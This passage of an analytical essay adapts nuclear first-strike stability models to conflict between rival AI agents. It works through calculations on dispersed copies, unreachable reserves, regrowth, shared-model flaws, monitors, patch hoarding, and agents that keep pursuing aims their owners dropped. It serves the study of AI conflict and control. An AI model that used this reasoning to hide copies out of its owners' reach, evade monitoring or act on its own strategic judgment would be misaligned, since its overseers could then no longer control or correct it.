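This formula was built for this translation, and the inputs are illustrative. Suppose a cautious victim retaliates only on strong evidence, so a is 0.4 and m is 0.02, while a hasty victim retaliates on weak evidence, so a is 0.8 and m is 0.5. If attacks by others are rare, with g at 0.1, the hasty victim deters much better, at 0.75R compared with 0.40R. If somebody else is certain to attack, with g at 1, the cautious victim deters better, at 0.38R compared with 0.30R. As cheap agents make third-party attacks more common, retaliating on weak evidence deters less.

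An attacker can imitate another side, making itself less likely to be blamed and the other side more likely. If nobody controls the attacking agent, a threat against the company that built it may deter no one.

### How many sides there are

The models assume that each side has a single set of goals, but an agent's copies may come to have different goals, for example because they receive different instructions or training. A reserve that has been out of contact for a year may still be pursuing aims its owner has dropped. If a few copies start an attack on their own, the victim can't easily tell whether the owner ordered it, so the owner may suffer for a decision it didn't make.

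Adding sides increases the number of pairs that could go to war. Two sides form one pair and ten form 45. If each pair had an independent 1 percent chance of war in a year, the chance of at least one war would be 1 percent with two sides and 36 percent with ten.

Canavan modelled three nuclear sides in the 2001 note on multilateral engagements. Two strong sides have about 5,000 warheads each, and a third starts with 300 and builds up. One of the strong sides must divide its forces between the other two, which don't fight each other. Adding the third side hardly affects the two strong ones. Each would expect a cost of more than 0.5 from a confrontation, compared with 0.38 for peace, partly because neither knows who would strike first.

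While the weak side has only 300 warheads, the strong side can hit it with about 2,200 and face fewer than 100 in return. The strong side's cost of striking first is then about 0.1, well below its cost of peace, so it is tempted to attack before the weak side can grow. The weak side can see this, so it may strike first if it gets the chance. Its cost of doing so is about 0.9, but its cost would be higher if it waited to be struck.

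Canavan concludes that the least stable pair determines the stability of all three. Treating the weak side and the second strong side as a single opponent removes the danger from the calculation. Canavan proposes that the strong side want less harm done to the weak side and make this known. The strong side's cost of peace would have to fall below 0.1, which means reducing L from 0.6 to about 0.11.

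AI agents are probably also tempted to attack a weak rival early, and the temptation may be more urgent for them because a new agent's force can grow in hours if it can find processors, whereas a country needs years to build up an arsenal. But a rival small enough to be tempting may also be too small to find. In Canavan's nuclear model, the strong side had to split its warheads between two opponents. An agent whose copies aren't used up in an attack could attack one opponent and then the other, so a second opponent protects the first less than it did in that model.

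Best and Bracken studied how missile defences built by the United States and Russia affect the temptation to strike first in a world with several nuclear powers. Defences usually increase that temptation when there are only two sides, but with many sides, small and medium-sized defences reduced it overall, because the other countries' reason to strike fell by more than that of the United States and Russia rose.

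For agents, repairing flaws is the closest equivalent to missile defence. One repair can stop many copies at once, so a weak agent with only one or two ways to attack could lose them all. Repairs by the strongest agents might therefore discourage weak ones even more than missile defences discourage small nuclear powers. Best and Bracken's result also shows that averages can mislead, since the overall measure improved while the two most powerful countries became more tempted to strike.

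### Rivals that run the same model

Opposing nuclear forces had separate designs, so a fault in an American missile didn't disable Soviet ones. Two rival agents could easily run the same weights, particularly if the best open model is much better than the alternatives. Suppose each side has a 5 percent chance that an attacker finds a flaw that removes all its copies at once. If the sides run unrelated models, the chance that both lose all their copies is one in 400. If they run the same model and the flaw is in the model itself, the chance is one in 20. If two sides share a model, a third side that runs a different one could disarm both by finding a single flaw.

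A shared flaw might make both sides more careful, because if one uses it to attack, the other's surviving copies may work out what happened and use it in return. But a side that repairs its own copies loses this reason for caution. If its rival suspects that the repair has just been finished, the rival has a reason to attack by some other route before the flaw can be used against it.

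## The stability index recalculated and the classic results tested

The stability index was 0.61 in the worked nuclear exchange, where each side had 1,000 missiles with three warheads each. For a software version, suppose each side is an AI agent with 1,000 sites and three running copies at each. Each attempt to remove the opponent from a site has a 60 percent chance of success. Each side has 1,000 systems it wants to keep, and L, the damage preference, is 0.5. These illustrative inputs match the missile example, so any change in the index comes from the change in assumptions.

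### One change at a time

The first change is that attacking no longer uses up the attacker, so all 3,000 copies can attack the opponent's sites and then things of value. As in the earlier calculation for reusable warheads, the first strike on value, F, rises from 900 to 3,000. Only 6.4 percent of sites survive, so the second strike, S, falls to 192. The costs are

C1 = (1 − e^(−0.192) + 0.5e^(−3)) / 1.5 = (0.175 + 0.025) / 1.5 = 0.133

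C2 = (1 − e^(−3) + 0.5e^(−0.192)) / 1.5 = (0.950 + 0.413) / 1.5 = 0.909

and the index is 0.133/0.909, or about 0.15. By Kent's reasoning about the cost of waiting, a side in this position would strike if it thought the chance of being attacked was more than 15 percent. With missiles, it had to be more than 61 percent sure.

The next three rows of the table each add one further assumption to this case.

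| Assumption | First strike on value (F) | Second strike on value (S) | C1 | C2 | Index (I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles, as before | 900 | 438 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Copies can attack again | 3,000 | 192 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Same, but the attacker has no route into 30% of sites | 3,000 | 1,034 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Same, but survivors regrow on 20% of their compute before replying | 3,000 | 600 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
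| Same, but survivors regrow to full strength before replying | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

With 30 percent of sites out of reach, the index returns almost to its nuclear value, but both sides lose much more in a war. The victim loses 95 percent of its value instead of 59 percent, and the attacker loses 64 percent instead of 35 percent.

The cost of peace, C0, is 0.33 when L is 0.5. C1 is lower than that in the second and fourth rows, so an attacker would do better by striking than by leaving its opponent alone. The margin is large in the second row and tiny in the fourth.

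Full regrowth gives an index of 1 only if at least one copy survives. Suppose that with probability c a single flaw lets the attacker remove every copy for good, and that otherwise the victim regrows to full strength, however little survives. If c is 5 percent, the ratio of the expected costs is still 0.93. The attacker's expected cost falls below the cost of peace only when c exceeds 50 percent.

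### Which input decides the outcome

The next table varies the unreachable share, h, and the share of compute that the victim can still use. In the middle column the victim replies at once with whatever survived. In the last column it waits until its copies have filled the remaining compute.

| Share | Index if this share of sites is unreachable | Index if this share of compute is usable |
|---|---|---|
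| 10% | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The columns are close because F is the same throughout, so the index depends only on how many copies reply. The middle column is a little higher because 6.4 percent of the reachable sites also survive. The unreachable share determines how many copies reply if the reply has to come within hours, and compute determines it if the reply can wait for days.

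Kill probability matters much less when some sites are out of reach. With every site reachable and no time to regrow, raising p from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts the index from 0.41 to 0.03. With 30 percent of sites unreachable, the same change cuts it from 0.71 to 0.54. This helps in judging stability between agents, because tests of p go out of date quickly, although h can change overnight too.

Attacking is worse than keeping the peace only if at least about 645 of the original 3,000 copies, or 22 percent, can reply. That threshold rises from 11 percent when L is 0.3 to 48 percent when L is 0.8. Returning the index to the nuclear value of 0.61 takes about 1,070 copies that can reply, or 36 percent of the force, whereas the nuclear side needed only 15 percent of its warheads to survive. The victim needs a larger reply here because the attacker keeps its whole force.

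### Fewer warheads on each missile

In the nuclear models, stability improves as the number of warheads per missile falls. The software counterpart is the number of copies at each site.

| Warheads or copies per site (m) | Index for missiles | Index for copies that can attack again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The index moves in the same direction in both columns, but the stability of single-warhead missiles doesn't carry over to copies. Canavan found that forces of these missiles have an index of about 1 at almost any size, because an attacker disarms itself faster than its victim. A copy that attacks a single-copy site loses nothing by trying, so keeping one copy per site is better than keeping three but doesn't remove the advantage of going first.

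Owners also have reasons to raise m. Running many sessions on one copy saves hardware, and large data centres run copies efficiently, so a side that is short of compute will tend to have a high m.

### Dispersal

Kent's 2008 RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, argues that sending submarines to sea, moving mobile missiles out of their garrisons and putting more bombers on alert all improve first-strike stability. Many people believed, and still believe, that putting forces on alert makes war more likely. Kent's group replied that a dispersed force is harder to destroy, which lowers its owner's cost of waiting and raises the enemy's cost of going first.

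The software version gives the same result at first. Suppose each side has 3,000 copies and chooses how many sites to spread them over. The index is 0.02 with ten copies at each of 300 sites, 0.15 with three at each of 1,000, and 0.66 with one at each of 3,000.

But an attacker whose copies survive can attack again. After a second attempt at each of the 3,000 sites, the index falls to 0.32, and after a third it is back to 0.15. Tripling the number of sites therefore gives the victim two extra rounds, or half a day at six hours per attempt. That delay helps a victim that notices the attack and can reply or disconnect in time, but does little for one that can't. Dispersal gives lasting protection only if the new sites need different routes, that is, if it raises h.

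Canavan (1997), in *Stability of Nuclear Forces Versus Weapons of Mass Destruction*, describes a case in which too much dispersal reduces stability. One side has 60 nuclear weapons, 12 on each of five carriers. The other has chemical or biological weapons of equal destructive capacity and can disperse them, which Canavan models by lowering the nuclear side's kill probability, p. The joint index for the two sides improves with moderate dispersal, is best when p is around 0.5, and falls with further dispersal. The nuclear side then stops aiming at weapons it can't hit and aims all 60 of its own at things of value, up from about 20. Because the nuclear side's weapons are still easy to destroy, the dispersed side can avoid that attack by striking first. Canavan adds that the nuclear side has a reason to use its weapons early in a crisis, before its opponent disperses.

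That mechanism works only if the attacker has to divide its weapons. Copies that can attack again already strike value targets at full strength, so there is no spare force to redirect. Suppose side A keeps its 1,000 reachable sites, while side B makes half of its own unreachable. A's index rises from 0.15 to 0.60 and B's from 0.15 to 0.19. Their product, the joint index, rises from 0.02 to 0.11, so one-sided dispersal does not lower it here.

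But it leaves B as tempted to strike first as before. B's cost of striking first depends on how many of A's copies survive to reply, so it is still 0.13, well below the cost of peace. A would now prefer peace to attacking, but it would still strike first if it were more than about 60 percent sure that B was about to.

In a passage that RAND quotes, Schelling argued that an enemy plainly safe from our first strike has one less reason to attack us, so its safety can be to our advantage. On this view, A should welcome B's dispersal, and B should want A to disperse too. This advice is difficult to follow, since helping an opponent fix its flaws means giving up one's own routes of attack.

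### Posture and numbers

Kent and colleagues concluded in 1988 that the types and posture of forces affect stability more than their numbers, and that cuts alone might make a first strike more tempting. RAND gives the example of a treaty that cuts missile submarines without increasing the proportion at sea. The treaty would weaken each side's ability to retaliate, because most of its safe retaliatory force is on those submarines.

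The software model gives the same result, within limits. With three copies at each site, halving the number of sites on both sides moves the index from 0.15 to 0.16, and doubling it moves the index to 0.24. Making 30 percent of the sites unreachable moves the index from 0.15 to 0.59. Very deep cuts also raise the index, to 0.52 when each side has only 100 sites, but this is misleading because the rise comes mainly from small forces doing less damage whoever goes first. C1 is then 0.26, still below the cost of peace, so each side would rather attack than not.

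Which sites a treaty cuts matters more than how many. In the case with 300 unreachable sites out of 1,000, the index is 0.59. If both sides give up their 300 unreachable sites, it falls to 0.14. If they each give up 300 reachable sites instead, it rises to 0.64, so only the second treaty would help, though both leave forces of the same size.

An agreement limiting the compute that inspectors could find might well improve first-strike stability, because it would cut the sites that are easiest to locate and leave hidden ones alone. RAND reports that some cheating on arms treaties could similarly improve stability, provided that each side knew the other had extra weapons but did not know where they were. Kent's group found this result "rather shocking" and chose not to emphasise it. Mutual knowledge of hidden reserves is harder to achieve between agents, since a rival has little reason to believe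 in a reserve it can't see.

Kent's group also advised leaders to treat an early alert in a crisis as stabilising. This was sound for missiles and submarines, because a submarine that leaves port doesn't gain warheads. An agent that responds to a warning by starting more copies also increases its striking power. If both sides double their copies at the same 1,000 sites, the stability index drops from 0.15 to 0.02, but if they put the extra copies at 1,000 new sites, it rises to 0.24. The advice therefore holds when agents spread their copies across more sites, but not when they just start more copies at existing ones. An opponent watching from outside may not be able to tell which is happening.

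RAND adds that forces that are safe every day are better than forces that leaders must act to protect in a crisis. This is even more true for agents, because a reserve that already runs somewhere out of reach creates no alarming burst of activity and doesn't depend on anyone reading a warning correctly.

### Defences that cope best with a weakened reply

President Reagan proposed in 1983 to defend the United States against ballistic missiles, and supporters argued that this would make the nuclear balance more stable. Kent and Thaler concluded that nationwide defences built in competition with the other side's missiles generally erode first-strike stability.

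RAND explains why with an invented example. The United States has 5,000 missile warheads, 2,000 of them in 1,000 silos and 3,000 on submarines at sea. The Soviet Union has 7,000, 5,000 of them accurate enough to destroy silos. Each side can shoot down 3,800 incoming warheads.

If the Soviet Union strikes first, it aims its 5,000 accurate warheads at the US silos. The US defence stops 3,800, and the remaining 1,200 destroy all but 800 of the warheads in the silos. Including those on submarines, the United States can reply with 3,800 warheads, and the Soviet defence stops them all. If the United States strikes first, the Soviet defence stops all 1,500 of its silo-killing warheads. The Soviet Union then replies with 7,000 warheads, and 3,200 get through.

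Kent called the Soviet position "conditional survival", meaning that the country would escape missile damage only if it struck first. Nobody had planned this. It resulted from both sides having the same defences.

Kent's group calculated the index for many combinations of defences. It was fairly high when neither side had defences and high again when both had very strong ones. In between was a "sinkhole" where the index was lowest, because each side could greatly limit its losses by striking first. Kent recalls showing this chart to a senior official of the missile defence programme, who pointed near the lowest point and said that was where they wanted to be.

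For agents, repairing flaws and using automated monitoring to stop attempts as they happen could together serve as missile defence. Nobody seems to have calculated how these affect first-strike stability, so the calculation here is an adaptation with illustrative inputs. It starts from the case where 30 percent of sites are unreachable and the index is 0.59. Both sides then gain the same defence, which works against each round of attempts, whether on sites, on value or in the reply.

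The number of replies that get through depends on whether a defence stops a fixed number of attempts or a fixed share of them. Suppose it can stop 1,000 out of 3,000. Two thirds of the attempts on the victim's sites get through, so the effective kill probability falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and about 1,350 copies survive. A defence that stops a fixed number then stops 1,000 of the copies' replies and lets about 350 through, while one that stops a fixed share stops a third of them and lets about 900 through.

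| Attempts stopped out of a full 3,000 | Index if the defence stops a fixed number | Index if it stops the same share of any attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 500 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 1,500 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| 2,500 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fixed-number column reproduces Kent's sinkhole. From 1,000 to 2,500 attempts, C1 is also below the cost of peace, so defences both sides built for protection would make attacking attractive. The fixed-share column has no dip.

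In *Evolution in Strategic Forces and Doctrine*, Canavan disagrees with the early analyses in a way that matches the second column. Defences that attack missiles just after launch reduce the first and second strikes about equally, so in Canavan's calculations they don't reduce stability. Canavan worries more about small "preferential" defences, which choose which targets to protect, because they help the side that strikes first more than the side that replies. A mix of the two could avoid the problem. *Crisis stability indices for adaptive two-layer defenses*, a Los Alamos report, similarly finds that defences can save some missiles without saving enough for a strong retaliation, and that a proper combination keeps the effect on stability small.

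Canavan also recalls Mikhail Gorbachev's remark at the Reykjavik summit that the United States could not build a shield against a Soviet first strike, but might build one good enough against a "ragged retaliation". This is the case shown in the fixed-number column.

Which column applies to software depends on the defence. A monitor that detects some kinds of attack and misses others, as Anthropic's did in its test of 40 simulated attacks, stops roughly the same share however many arrive. A team of people investigating alerts can handle only so many an hour, so it stops something closer to a fixed number. A full attack would swamp the team, but it might easily handle a crippled opponent's retaliation. Automating the investigation, with enough spare compute to keep up with a full attack, may therefore be better for stability than a good monitor backed by a small staff, though it would also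 take people out of a decision that could start a war.

Repairs work differently, because their effect depends on when a side makes them. If both sides repair their flaws steadily in peacetime, each becomes harder to reach, h rises, and so does the index. But an attacker can save its repairs for the moment it strikes. If, in the 30 percent case, the attacker closes half the routes its victim had been keeping for a reply, S falls from 1,034 to about 520 and the index from 0.59 to 0.34. C1 drops to 0.29, so the attacker now does better by striking than by keeping the peace. The victim can't do the same in reply, because the attacker has already used its own routes. A side that hoards fixes for flaws in its own sites is, in this respect, preparing to attack, even if it only wants to keep its knowledge of the flaws secret.

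Low levels of defence do less harm. Kent and Thaler thought there might be a level at which American and Soviet defences could stop an accidental launch or a third country's attack without undermining stability between the two. In the software case, a defence that stops 100 attempts in each round lowers the index only from 0.59 to 0.57, and it would completely stop a rogue agent with fewer than 100 copies. Modest defences may even help overall when there are many sides, as Best and Bracken found for nuclear powers.

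In the RAND work, the index is high when only one side has strong defences, because the undefended side suffers badly whether it goes first or second. The same result holds for agents. If one agent has a defence that stops all 3,000 attempts and its opponent has none, both indices are exactly 1, which here means only that the defended agent has no need to hurry. It can still destroy nearly everything its opponent values at a cost of 0.02, compared with 0.33 for leaving it alone.

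### Doubt about who will strike first

Canavan argued in 2001 that the index leaves out something that holds both sides back. In Canavan's game, each side decides whether to enter a confrontation. If either does, both are in it, and chance determines which of them gets the opportunity to strike first. A side that puts its own chance of going first at u expects to pay

u × C1 + (1 − u) × C2

It gains by starting the confrontation only if this is less than C0, which means that u must be greater than

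(C2 − C0) / (C2 − C1)

In Canavan's example of five-warhead missiles, C1 was 0.33, C2 was 0.74 and C0 was 0.38, so the threshold is 0.36/0.41, which gives the 88 percent. The two sides' chances add up to 1, so neither side gains as long as each one's chance is between 0.12 and 0.88.

Equal forces always leave some room for doubt to work. The average of C1 and C2 is

(2 − (1 − L)(e^(−kS) + e^(−kF))) / (2(1 + L))

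Both exponentials are less than 1 whenever the strikes do any damage, so if L is below 1 the average is always greater than L/(1 + L), the cost of peace. Two evenly matched sides that each think they have an equal chance of going first will therefore never prefer war, even when their forces are as exposed as in the case with an index of 0.15. This derivation extends Canavan's model and doesn't cover a side that cares more about hurting its opponent than about protecting itself.

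How far from even the odds can move depends on the forces:

- If copies can attack again and nothing else protects them, neither side gains while each one's chance of going first is between 0.26 and 0.74.
- If survivors can regrow on 20 percent of their compute, the range is 0.03 to 0.97.
- If 30 percent of sites are unreachable, C1 is above C0 and even certainty of going first wouldn't make war worthwhile.

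Unequal forces also narrow the range. Canavan modelled forces on American and Russian arsenals at successive stages of arms reduction and found that, at most stages, the side with the less vulnerable weapons would see a reason to fight once its chance of going first passed about 0.6.

This restraint disappears when one agent is confident that it is faster. If an agent with reusable copies is 90 percent sure of moving first, its expected cost of war is 0.9 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.91, or 0.21, well below its cost of 0.33 under peace. The slower side's expected cost is 0.83, and it can't avoid the war because either side can start one alone.

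Canavan's two chances add up to 1 because both sides know the true odds, but real opponents may not. An agent can time its own copies but not its rival's, so two agents could each conclude that they are faster. If both are 90 percent sure, each expects a cost of 0.21 and starts a confrontation whose average cost is really 0.52. With Canavan's nuclear figures, each side would expect 0.37 and the average would be 0.54. The danger therefore comes more from confidence in speed than from speed itself, and a side that boasts about its speed to frighten a rival may make matters worse if the rival has similar data about itself.

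Moving first also helps only if the attacker can get through most of its work before the victim reacts. In the case with reusable copies and no other protection, attacking beats peace only if fewer than 645 copies are able to reply, and getting below that number takes about 1.7 attempts at each site. If each attempt takes hours, a lead of a few seconds barely helps against a victim that notices and responds. The advantage that would matter is secrecy, because an attacker already hidden inside its opponent's sites has in effect moved first, whichever side reacts faster in the crisis.

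Robert Powell's stability result is one of those less likely to carry over to AI agents. As Canavan reports, Powell, a political scientist, showed that a game of this kind is completely stable even when striking first has an advantage, because any state would rather submit than fight a general nuclear war. Canavan answers that this follows from the costs Powell chose, which amount to assuming that C1 is always above C0. That assumption is reasonable for a war that destroys both countries but not for limited strikes on military targets. Wars between software agents look much more like the limited kind, because the agents have backups and there are no nuclear explosions.

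Canavan's result implies that an agent known never to attack first removes a restraint on its opponent, because doubt about who will go first restrains a side only if the other side might strike. The opponent can then be certain of going first, and its expected cost is C1. When 30 percent of sites are unreachable, that certainty is harmless unless L is above 0.68. When copies can attack again and nothing else protects them, it is harmless only if L is below 0.18. An owner who wants to train an agent never to strike first would therefore do well to put enough of its copies out of reach beforehand.
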